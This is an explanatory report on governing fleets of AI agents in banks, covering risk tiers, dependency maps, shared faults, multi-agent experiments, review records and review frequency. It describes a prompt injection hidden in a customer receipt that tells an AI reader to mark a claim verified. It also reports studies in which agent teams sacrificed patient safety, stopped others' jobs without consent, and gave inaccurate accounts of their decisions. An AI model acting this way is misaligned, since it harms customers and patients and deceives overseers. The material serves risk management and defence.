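Impact scores range from 1 to 10 and autonomy scores from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. Tool points are capped at 20 so that a long list of harmless tools doesn't inflate the result. In one example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores only 9.2. An agent needs at least 28.5 points for the top tier and 15.2 for the middle one.

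The two methods differ most in how they treat human approval. Suppose an agent has an impact of 9 and the maximum score for tools, but its autonomy is 1 because a person approves each of its actions. Its risk is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, which puts it in the lowest tier. Under ARC, an agent that executes transactions is high-risk regardless of who approves them. A reviewer would need to find out how carefully the approver checks payments, because ARC is too strict if she really examines each one, while the weighted sum greatly understates the risk if she clicks through 400 a day.

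### A harmless agent that feeds a dangerous one

Now suppose the card department connects the receipt-reading agent to the refund agent. The receipt-reading agent extracts the shop, date and amount from whatever customers send in and passes them on. It can't pay anyone or change any record.

On its own, the receipt reader looks fairly safe. In ARC it might score 2 for temporal coupling, because it is part of a chain, and 2 for data sensitivity, which makes it medium-risk. Under the weighted sum, with an impact of 2, full autonomy and one read-only tool, it scores 6.2 and falls in the lowest tier. But a customer could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a receipt that tells any AI system reading it to report the claim as verified. If the receipt reader follows the instruction, the refund agent pays, and the bank loses as much as if the refund agent had made the mistake itself.

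Liu and colleagues give a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it. This rule would raise the receipt reader from medium to high risk, but only if the bank registered the pair as one system rather than separately.

Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, a low rating also means lighter testing. Top-tier agents must pass tests for prompt injection before release, while those in the lowest tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. The receipt reader would therefore skip the prompt injection tests, which it needs most. An assessor could avoid this by counting the refund agent's losses in the reader's impact score, which the definition of impact arguably allows.

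A simple fix is to give each agent at least the tier of the most dangerous agent that uses its output, unless an independent check sits between them. For instance, if the refund agent confirmed the amount with the card ledger, a forged receipt couldn't inflate it. The rule would put some routine agents in the top tier, such as one that looks up customer records for thirty others. The extra work seems justified, since an error in that agent could reach all thirty.

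To apply this rule, a bank needs a map of which agents depend on which. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw one as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output or calls on it as a tool. If an agent fails its tests, software blocks every agent reachable by following the arrows from it. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this blocks all the agents downstream of the failure and no others. If agents form a loop, the method treats each pass around it as a separate set of agents, up to a fixed number of passes.

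In a test on a simulated fleet of 17 agents, an agent that executes trades fails. The software blocks the six agents downstream and leaves the other ten running. It also adds 15 points to an agent's risk score for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. A report formatter with one failed agent and two blocked ones upstream rises from 4.8 points to 29.8. Reviewers can tell from the increase that the problem comes from the formatter's position in the fleet rather than the formatter itself.

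The result follows from the blocking rule, so the simulation mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. All four top-tier agents sit at the start of their chains, so the simulation only shows failures spreading from dangerous agents to safer ones. The receipt reader is a safer agent that a more dangerous one, the refund agent, depends on. The rule would cover this case too, because it applies regardless of tier. If the receipt reader failed a test, the refund agent would stop, and customers would wait until staff took over.

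The map relies on people to declare the links between agents. If one agent writes to a shared spreadsheet and another reads it, the map may not show that link. Reviewers can compare the declared links with access logs to find agents that use the same files.

### Faults that agents share

Agents can also fail together without passing anything to each other. An update to a base model may cause every agent that runs on it to misread dates. A faulty currency tool can give twenty agents the same wrong exchange rate, and a thief who steals one shared credential can use the access of every agent that relies on it. If a supplier goes offline, all its agents stop. Each department sees its own agent fail and may treat the failure as a local problem. A reviewer can look for these common-cause failures in advance by grouping the inventory by base model, tool, credential and supplier instead of by department.

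Suppose a bank has 40 agents, each with a 2% chance of failing in any quarter. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail in the same quarter is about 0.12%. If a single shared fault causes every failure, all 40 agents fail together in 2% of quarters.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per quarter | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Quarters with no failures | 45% | 98% |
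| Quarters with five or more failures | 0.12% | 2% |
| Average number of failures in the worst 2% of quarters | About 3.5 | 40 |

Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, so reviews of single agents would find no difference. The fleet with the shared fault would look better most of the time, because it would fail on average only once every 50 quarters, or about every twelve years. A clean incident log is therefore poor evidence that agents don't share a weakness.

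Real fleets lie in between. If a shared fault accounted for only a quarter of each agent's 2% risk, the chance of five or more failures would be about 0.5%, more than four times the figure for independent failures.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, develop this argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives only their own views. Risk managers often allow for diversification. A bank with a thousand unrelated loans, for example, can set aside less money because it can assume that they won't all default at once. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared base model undermines this reasoning for a large fleet of agents, because adding agents that run on the same model does not dilute the risk that the model itself fails.

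In the example, if agents fail independently, an average of about 9% of them would stop in the worst 2% of quarters in a fleet of 40, but only about 4% in a fleet of 400. With a shared fault, the average is 100% for both fleets. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a minimum level of loss remains in the worst cases however large the fleet grows. Dividing the fleet into segments affects how faults spread between agents, but only preventing the shared fault or removing the shared dependence lowers that minimum.

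They go further and argue that monitoring cannot remove this risk when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the irreversible action. That is reasonable for a payment that leaves the bank in a second, and less so for one that waits overnight. They also say that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet calibrated the model to real data. So the argument against diversification credit is strong in principle, but it can't tell a bank how much of its agents' risk is shared. (Nagaraj also co-wrote the graph paper, so the two works are not independent support for each other.)

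Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one base model in advance. But a bank with three base models must test and maintain all three, and models from different developers may still make some of the same mistakes. An easier first step is to decide which agents must not fail together. For example, if the refund agent and the agent that checks refunds for fraud run on the same model, the bank might move one of them to another.

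### Agents acting on one another

Some risks arise only when agents work together. One cause is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents requested resources to complete eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs with no extra information, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The overall share of requests for the main option was nearly the same with common and different numbers, but the agents in each group divided themselves between the options better when their numbers differed. Agents running on another model, Haiku, chose the same option every time.

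Teams can also be less careful than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

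The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed, over about 30 runs for each model and set-up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. On a third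 set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for one older model and smaller for most of the rest. A bank can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. Teams tested the finished software less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix a problem when they found one. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Another AI model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased the labels.

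Telling agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions stressed safety. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. Because that agent could change any part of the system, it resembles a strong first-line owner more than a second-line reviewer. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams of agents built on other models may behave differently.

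The agents in that experiment shared a task, but agents within a company often work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinating agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had a separate agent. It used 77 simulated scenarios and up to five models from three developers. The agents had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

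Teams that could exchange messages generally did worse than the coordinator. On the computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

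In the group bookings, messages often arrived too late. One person would make a specific request, such as leaving an item out of a shared order. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised it, but that agent had received the request before committing in only 47% to 67% of these runs. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 cases without changes, 45.5% honoured the request. Putting a lead agent in charge of the checkout raised this only to 47.4%, but blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

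The remedies varied with the setting. A lead agent with clear priorities greatly improved the use of the computing budget. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator. The scenarios were artificial and deliberately short of resources, so they can't show how often such failures happen in real companies. The results suggest that a bank should test a fix in the setting where it will be used.

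Such conflicts could easily arise in a bank. Suppose the fraud department has an agent that freezes suspicious accounts, and the refund department has one that pays customers whose claims look valid. A customer under investigation disputes a payment, and the refund agent transfers the money to an account elsewhere an hour before the fraud agent freezes the one it has identified. Both agents stay within their limits, so a reviewer who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong. She would need to see both on the same map, ask which decision takes priority, and have the two teams test their agents together.

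## What reviewers examine and how they test it

For an agent in the organisation's own top risk tier, governance reviewers would normally ask for twelve records:

- the risk assessment
- the approval and its conditions
- the list of permissions and tools
- validation and test results
- monitoring thresholds and breaches
- human-oversight records
- incidents
- exceptions
- the change log
- supplier documents
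- the latest shutdown test
- the retirement record, once the agent has gone.

A reviewer checks that each record exists, is current, is adequate for the decisions people base on it, and matches the running agent. Checking that a record exists takes minutes, but she should also look at its date, because a risk assessment written the week she asked for it can't have informed an approval from June. Checking that a record matches the agent takes longest because it requires evidence from the live system. In October, this check showed that the refund agent didn't match its records.

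| Record | Current if | Adequate if | To check the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It covers today's customers, tools and limits | It considers deliberate abuse and the worst plausible loss | Recalculate the largest daily loss from the live settings |
| Approval | No condition or end date has passed | The signatory had the authority, and the limits are specific | Compare each limit with the live setting |
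| Permissions and tools | The owner has confirmed it since the last change | Every permission has a reason | Get a fresh export from the access system |
| Test results | They cover the present model, instructions and tools | They include hard and hostile cases | Repeat a few tests on the version in use |
| Monitoring | Staff have revisited the thresholds since the work changed | Someone can act on each alert in time | Cause a harmless breach and wait for the alert |
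| Human oversight | It covers this quarter's approvers | It shows time taken, edits and rejections | Find an approval for every payment that needed one |
| Incidents | It runs up to last week | It gives causes as well as fixes | Search complaints and reversed payments for missing cases |
| Exceptions | None has expired | Each has a substitute control | Look for rule-breaking settings with no exception |
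| Change log | It includes the latest release | It gives the reason, tests and approver | Compare it with the software's version history |
| Supplier documents | They describe the version in use | They cover data use, limits and notice of changes | Check the model identifier in the agent's logs |
| Shutdown test | It follows the last major change | It includes queued work and the manual fallback | Watch the team repeat it |
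| Retirement record | Staff completed it soon after the agent's last use | It covers credentials, logs and dependent agents | Confirm that the old credentials no longer work |

No regulator prescribes exactly these twelve records for agents. The EU's AI Act will require several of them for systems it classifies as high-risk, and the FSB's documentation list is voluntary. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that Singapore's central bank will expect firms to manage AI risks throughout the AI life cycle. Its guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms can phase them in. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) added that the central bank plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

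### What a sound record contains

A risk assessment should describe what could go wrong, who would suffer and how badly, before and after controls. The FSB calls the risk before controls inherent and the risk after them residual. The reviewer should concentrate on the gap between the two, because it depends on controls that she can test. Suppose the card department considers false claims a high risk before controls and a moderate one afterwards because a clerk approves large payments. The reviewer then needs to see how the clerk checks those payments.

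An approval should state who gave it, which version of the agent it covers, the agent's permitted uses and limits, and when the approval ends. Approvals often come with conditions, such as a fraud test within 60 days. Each condition needs its own owner and due date, or the deadline may pass without anyone noticing.

The list of permissions and tools should show which systems the agent can read, which it can change and who approved each permission. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard record of what an agent may do, gives the example of a policy that allows an agent only to read data while its credential also lets it write. Reviewers can also compare the permissions with how the agent uses them. The FSB warns that an agent querying more databases than its task needs may be drifting beyond its scope. A permission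 that the agent hasn't used all quarter is a good candidate for removal.

Test results mean more if testers set the pass marks in advance. The FSB prefers this approach, with separate thresholds for acceptable results, results that need investigation and serious problems. For an agent, testers also need to judge the steps it took, since it can reach the right answer by reading files it wasn't allowed to open. Hsu and colleagues propose testing routine and difficult tasks, requests outside the agent's scope, hostile inputs, tool failures and slow handovers to people. They would repeat the runs and set some minimum requirements that the agent must meet even if its average score is good. Reviewers should also keep a record of failed tests. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business after tests showed that it did not consistently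 beat the existing model.

Monitoring records should list each threshold, who receives the alert, how fast they must respond and what they did about each breach. IBM Promontory's consultancy paper *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* assigns the monitoring tools and the containment of problems to the first line, while the second line sets escalation thresholds and studies patterns in incidents. A quarter without breaches may mean that the agent behaved well or that the thresholds are too loose.

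A list of approvals in human-oversight records doesn't show that anybody thought about the proposals. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether their screen shows what the action will affect. They also suggest occasionally inserting wrong proposals to see how many the approvers catch, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If approvers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They add that such tests need safeguards to prevent managers from using the results to punish staff.

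Reviewers look for incident records that give the date, harm, cause and fix, name any other agents that share the weakness, and include near misses. A list of exceptions records when someone has allowed an agent to break a rule for a limited time. Each entry should have a reason, a signature, a substitute control and an end date. If a department renews the same exception every quarter, either the rule or the agent probably needs to change.

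The change log should cover more than software releases. IBM Promontory would require a formal risk assessment, validation and approval for any change to an agent's model parameters, prompts, tools or behavioural logic. The FSB suggests keeping numbered versions of prompts, the written instructions to the model, so that staff can restore an earlier one.

Supplier documents include contracts, certificates and model cards, in which developers summarise a model's intended use, test results and limitations. They rarely contain the information a bank most needs. The FSB notes that a card may describe how a supplier built a model without explaining how a bank can safely connect it to its own systems. A certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management of AI in general and isn't evidence about a particular agent. Singapore's new guidelines hold firms accountable for AI that third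 parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a supplier won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests extra testing, closer human oversight or restricting the product to low-risk work.

A shutdown record should show who stopped the agent, how much time passed before its last action, what happened to unfinished work and how staff carried on without the agent. For some agents, a gradual handover to people is safer than a sudden stop.

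Retired agents can cause trouble if their credentials still work. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, propose giving every agent an expiry date, revoking its credentials automatically when it retires and keeping its decision logs. They would measure the median time to revoke credentials and count "orphan" agents, which run without an active owner or approval. In their maturity scale, organisations at the second of four levels revoke credentials within 14 days, and those at the top within 48 hours. Reviewers could use these measures, but the evidence that the approach works comes from a simulation in which Prakash and colleagues chose the probabilities.

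### How many files to check

Reviewers can't read every refund decision or change record, so they take samples. Suppose 5% of a large set of files are defective. The chance that a randomly chosen file is sound is 0.95, and the chance that all of 59 such files are sound is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

A reviewer who checks 59 files therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one defect. Rarer defects need much larger samples.

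| Share of files with a defect | Random files needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A smaller sample will do if there are few files to begin with. Suppose 6 agents in a fleet of 120 have defective files and the reviewer checks 47 agents. She misses the problem only if all six are among the 73 she left out. The chance of that is 73/120 for the first, then 72/119 for the second, and so on:

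(73 × 72 × 71 × 70 × 69 × 68) ÷ (120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115) ≈ 0.047

So 47 agents are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every defect she sees. If she spots only four out of five, she needs 74 files instead of 59. A clean sample makes a defect rate of 5% or more unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every file is sound.

Random samples often miss problems in small groups. A random sample of 59 of the refund agent's September cases would include about three small-business disputes. The agent got one in ten of those disputes wrong, so the sample would have a 26% chance of catching at least one such error. Sampling 29 small-business disputes instead would raise that chance to 95%. Reviewers should sample new customers, new tools and unusually large payments separately.

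Sampling is also a bad way to choose among agents that could each do serious harm. If just one of 120 agents is defective, a reviewer who checks 47 has only a 39% chance of finding it, and would have to check 114 for a 95% chance. It makes more sense to examine every agent in the top tier, and in any group that is small or whose agents differ so much that checking one reveals little about the others. A bank with 12 high-risk agents and 108 others could examine all 12, sample the rest, and sample decisions within each of the 12. Where software can compare approvals with live settings, it should cover the whole fleet, because checking another agent takes almost no extra work.

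### One quarterly review from start to finish

In the invented refund agent example, the risk function gives the agent a new approval from the start of November, after the October findings. The agent may pay up to 400 refunds a day of up to $500 each, to personal cardholders only, and a clerk must approve every bank transfer. In January, the reviewer examines how the agent performed in November and December.

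She begins by asking the card department for its records on the agent and for complete lists of refunds, approvals and changes, because examples the department picked would probably be its better ones. She gets the payments ledger and the access export directly from the teams that run those systems. The ledger lists 21,400 refunds and the agent's log lists 21,388, so 12 payments have no record of how the agent reached its decision.

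Next, she draws 59 refunds at random from the ledger rather than the log, so that unlogged payments have the same chance of selection as logged ones. She also reads all nine entries in the change log, which are too few to be worth sampling.

The next step is re-performance, an auditor's term for independently repeating the work. An experienced disputes clerk from another team decides the 59 claims from the original documents, without seeing what the agent did. He agrees with the agent on 57. One of the two disagreements is a matter of judgement. In the other, the agent accepted a receipt with an altered date. One clear error in 59 is within the department's 3% tolerance, so the reviewer doesn't record a finding but does pass the receipt to the fraud team.

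The reviewer has the engineers retest two of the controls on a test copy of the agent. The agent correctly refuses a claim for $501. But when the engineers shut it down with a full queue, 23 refunds still go out over the next 11 minutes, although the agent stops within two minutes according to the shutdown record.

The approval records list a clerk's name against each of the 900 bank transfers. The clerks rejected none of them and approved half in under six seconds. The reviewer can't tell from the logs why they rushed, so she interviews two clerks without their manager present. They explain that the approval screen shows only a name and an amount, and that they have to log in to another system to read the claim.

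For each finding, she records the rule, what she found, the evidence, the cause and the likely harm. Official guidance on agents doesn't set a severity scale or deadlines, so this bank uses its own. The bank considers how much harm a defect could do, how likely that harm is and whether another control would catch the defect.

| Finding | Severity | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve bank transfers without seeing the claim | High | 30 days, with a second clerk checking transfers over $200 until then |
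| Queued refunds go out after a shutdown | High | 30 days |
| The log is missing 12 refunds | Medium | 90 days |
| The risk assessment names an owner who left in November | Low | Next review |

The card department can correct the facts and dispute the ratings. It says the first finding should be rated medium because no transfer has gone wrong. The reviewer keeps it at high because the clerk is the only check on a payment the bank may be unable to recover. They record the disagreement in the report.

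Findings need an escalation route that the department can't block. At this bank, a finding rated high that passes its deadline goes to the chief risk officer, and after another 30 days to the board's risk committee. An executive may accept the risk instead of fixing it, but must sign the acceptance and give it an end date. The department can't close its own findings, so once the engineers report that the queue now stops, the reviewer watches the shutdown test again.

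The FSB lists risk reports, performance reports, failures and the action taken, and audit reports among the information that boards use. For these reviews, the board doesn't need details such as missing log entries, and one page might be enough. It could give the number of high-risk agents, how many the second line examined, the high-severity findings still open or overdue, the risks that executives accepted and any problem that several agents share. It should also mention anything the reviewers couldn't test. A single green, amber or red rating for the whole fleet would hide most of this.

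### A published checklist

*Governance Cadence*, a February 2026 guide in the FSI Agent Governance Framework for financial firms, includes a six-item checklist for quarterly reviews and allows two to four hours for the whole list. The primary owner is the administrator of the Microsoft platform on which staff build agents.

| Item | Listed owner | Whose work it is |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors, which link agents to other services, and breaches of data rules | Platform administrator | First line |
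| Environment, sharing and channel settings | Platform administrator | First line |
| AI features and outside models switched on | AI governance lead | First line applies the settings, second line challenges them |
| New, inactive or wrongly classified agents | AI governance lead | First line keeps the inventory, second line tests it |
| Security incidents, violations and near misses | Security team | First line handles them, second line looks for patterns |
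| User permissions, administrator roles and service accounts | Identity administrator | First line, with second-line sampling |

Most of the quarterly checklist is first-line work. The platform administrator would be judging settings that he maintains, and the checklist mostly calls for counts and lists, such as the number of violations and the connectors that staff requested. A compliance officer signs it at the end, but it doesn't require her to open a file, repeat a test or talk to anybody. It gives every action an owner and a due date, but it has no sampling, severity ratings or route for overdue items.

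The checklist is still useful as preparation. If the administrators complete it in the last week of the quarter, the reviewer can start with reasonably fresh lists and spend her time checking them. The guide leaves testing procedures to its half-yearly review. It also recommends keeping quarterly minutes for seven years, which would help an auditor.

### When the papers are in order and the agent isn't

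The main objection to governance reviews is that an agent can misbehave while all its documents are in order. The first line writes most of the records, and teams learn to produce the tidy ones that reviewers reward. Some of the evidence comes from the agent, which can give a fluent but inaccurate explanation of how it reached a decision.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, develops this objection into a theory. Han calls the difference between the evidence needed to justify an agent's authority and the evidence the firm has kept the "verifiability gap". Han defines the value of an explanation as its coverage (the share of relevant steps on record) multiplied by its faithfulness (how accurately the record reflects what drove the decision), so more records add nothing if faithfulness is zero. Han doesn't measure coverage or faithfulness, and the four studies focus on whether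 anyone could reproduce a past decision.

In the first study, Han gave the same instructions and 32 invented financial cases to four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, released over 185 days. The second version's usual decision matched the first's in every case, but the third and fourth matched it in about 29 of the 32. All the changed decisions were more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth versions differed from the first on different cases, so an auditor couldn't tell from a stable overall agreement rate which past decisions to recheck.

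Han's second study compared a single agent with a chain of ten, all running on the same small model. With random variation reduced as far as possible, each set-up made the same decisions every time it ran, but the two set-ups agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. When Han allowed random variation in the ten-agent chain, its written steps differed between runs in all 32 cases, but its final decision differed in only 25. In the other seven, a log of final decisions alone would not have shown that the steps had changed.

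The third study examined a conventional credit-scoring model, not an agent, before and after the developer refreshed it with more data. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall, but they treated 23 of 1,937 applicants differently. One applicant's score moved from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just across the 0.55 threshold, which turned a refusal into a referral. An auditor could have reproduced the refusal only by running the old version.

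The fourth study shows the risk of relying on reproducibility alone. Han gave 32 real credit applications to a small model and fixed its settings so that it repeated its record word for word. The model would have scored perfectly on a test of consistency, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit model had refused.

Han concludes that model cards and static logs of prompts can't justify an agent's past actions. The studies support this only indirectly, since none tested what auditors could work out from model cards or logs. But a model card describes a model in general, so it can hardly explain why an agent refused a particular applicant. The evidence against thin logs is stronger, because different steps can lead to the same final decision. The agent chains mostly ran on small models, and Han's cases can't show how often such failures happen in real banks.

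Han's remedy is an "executable evidence bundle", a package that lets someone run the decision again. It contains the model, the exact data that each tool returned, the settings that control random variation, the messages between agents and the policy thresholds in force at the time. An auditor could use it to replay the refund agent's handling of the claim with the altered receipt, changing one fact at a time to see which ones affected the decision.

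Most banks can't assemble such a package for a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier won't hand over the model. Asking for a fixed version helps but doesn't guarantee the same decision every time. In Han's tests, a hosted model with a fixed version and minimal random variation still gave a different decision in one of 320 runs, while a local model gave none. Suppliers can also withdraw the settings needed for a replay, and one newer Claude model no longer accepts the setting that minimises variation. Han says a bank in this position must either give the agent less authority or run a model on its own computers.

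A bank using a hosted model can still keep the inputs, tool responses, instructions, version number, messages and final action. A reviewer can use these records to see which facts the agent had and judge whether its decision was right, as the disputes clerk did with the 59 refunds without using the model. But the bank can't test why the agent decided as it did, which matters more for refusing a loan than for refunding $40.

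Logs are also better evidence if the agent doesn't write them. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes an industry framework with checkpoints that verify and record each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. Firms have tested the framework in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. A log from these checkpoints would show the refund agent's attempts to exceed its limit as well as the payments it made.

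The objection is much weaker against a review like January's, in which a second clerk decided real cases afresh and the engineers repeated the shutdown. Even then, the reviewer sees only the cases she samples and the situations she thinks to test.

### A common format for the evidence

Each bank keeps these records in its own way, which makes it hard for an examiner or a business partner to compare agents. In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues propose the Agent Reliability Profile, a standard summary of each agent as a bank has configured it. MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, sponsors the project.

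The one claim in a profile is that the agent works reliably within stated boundaries, and tests can disprove it. The boundaries cover how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For the refund agent, the claim might be that it reliably handles card disputes from personal cardholders, asks a clerk for help in defined cases, and may read records, write to customers and pay refunds of up to $500. The profile would also list forbidden actions, such as opening savings accounts.

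The profile adds the evidence behind each entry and its source, such as a measurement, a live setting, a document or an owner's statement. It shows any conflict between a policy and a setting, and lists changes that would make the profile invalid. The refund agent's new transfer tool and new customers would probably both have counted as such changes last summer.

Hsu and colleagues define three levels of assurance. At level 1, the bank compiles the profile from documents and settings without running anything. At level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at level 3 a qualified outside assessor runs the same tests. Each of the four boundaries gets its own level, and the lowest is the profile's overall level. If the bank had tested the refund agent's actions and controls but had only a manager's word that clerks read the claims, the profile would be level 1 overall. A bank's own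 second line could raise a profile only to level 2, even if it was fully independent of the card department.

The proposal is promising because its record includes a comparison of documents with live settings. But it has no pilot results yet, and its first planned test will only check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. The two lower levels rely on a bank's own reporting. The profile also leaves out fairness, explainability, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cyber security. A refund agent could have a valid profile and stay within every limit while wrongly refusing more claims from older customers, and the reviewer would have to find that problem some other way.

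## How often to review, and what should trigger a review early

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom want reviews of AI agents to suit the risk, and they leave organisations to choose the interval. None of them sets a quarterly cycle, and nothing reported about Singapore's new guidelines suggests that Singapore does.

### What official texts ask for

The Federal Reserve and the OCC used to expect American banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, under their 2011 guidance on model risk. The annual review could be light, since a bank could simply conclude that its earlier validation still held. The regulators also expected banks to validate material changes to a model, even if its annual review was not yet due.

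In the April 2026 replacement, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies do not specify an interval for validation. They say its timing and frequency vary with the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical limits such as poor data. When a bank extends a model to a new use, they call it sound practice to consider further analysis and reassess the controls. The agencies excluded agents from this guidance.

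Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system legally classed as high-risk must manage its risks continuously, with "regular systematic review and updating". The Act doesn't define "regular", but it does require a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before going on the market, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

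The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to revalidate models periodically. Its 2023 statement on model risk, SS1/23, lets the frequency depend on a model's tier. The statement covers models in general and has no separate timetable for agents.

Tan reported that respondents to a consultation by Singapore's central bank strongly supported principles-based guidelines proportionate to risk. Firms must meet the first group of expectations from October 2027 and the second by October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first group covers oversight and risk-management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle and firms' capability to manage AI. Neither account mentions a fixed review interval.

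### Where the quarterly habit comes from

The quarterly interval for reviews probably comes from other reporting and meeting schedules. Many companies report their results quarterly, and boards and risk committees often meet at the same interval. A risk function that must report to a committee on its agents every quarter will find it convenient to review them just beforehand.

Practitioners then write the habit into their frameworks. *Governance Cadence*, the guide with the six-item checklist, schedules a review at the end of each calendar quarter, a half-day session every June and December, and a full day with executives near year-end. All three coincide in December, when many staff are away.

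The guide also shows how scheduled reviews can lag behind events. It places the check for new regulations in the annual review, and its February 2026 edition lists the 2011 model-risk guidance among the texts to check. The agencies replaced that guidance in April. An organisation that relied only on this schedule would have learned of the change in the fourth quarter, at least five months later.

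A convenient interval may still be a good one. That depends on how quickly agents change and how much harm an unnoticed defect does.

### How quickly a file goes out of date

Suppose material changes to an agent happen at random, at an average rate of r per month. A change is material if it makes the approval, risk assessment or test results wrong in a way that matters. The chance of no such change in T months is e^(−rT), so the chance that the agent's file is out of date by then is:

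1 − e^(−rT)

With one material change every two months on average (r = 0.5), the chance after a quarter is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

| Average time between material changes | After one month | After a quarter | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months (r = 0.1) | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| Two months (r = 0.5) | 39% | 78% | Over 99% |
| One month (r = 1) | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

A rate of 0.5 material changes a month is plausible. The four versions of Claude Opus in Han's first study spanned 185 days, so a new one arrived about every two months. Not every release is a material change, and the second version's usual decisions matched the first's. If only the third and fourth versions count, the rate is about 0.33 a month, and the chance of at least one material change within a quarter is 63%. But the base model is only one part of an agent, and the invented refund agent went through three material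 changes between July and September without a new model.

At r = 0.5, a file that a reviewer corrects every quarter is out of date about 48% of the time. Monthly reviews would reduce this to 21%. To keep the chance of finding an outdated file below 10%, the reviewer would have to check it every six days, so scheduled reviews alone are not enough for an agent that changes this often.

In practice, changes tend to come in bunches. For example, a team that moves to a new base model may rewrite the agent's instructions in the same week. At the same average rate, bunching produces more quarters with no changes and more with several. The formula then overstates how often files are out of date, but the outdated files contain more errors.

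Rapid AI progress is another reason to revisit old assessments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows 1.8-fold in a quarter and tenfold in a year.

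An agent gains these abilities only when somebody moves it to a newer model. A permission that looked harmless may then become dangerous, because the new model can complete a sequence of steps that the old one couldn't. An agent that stays on the same version still faces fraudsters with better tools. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly forged receipts are improving, but it does suggest that a risk assessment based on what AI can't do should be valid only for a short time.

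### The cheapest interval

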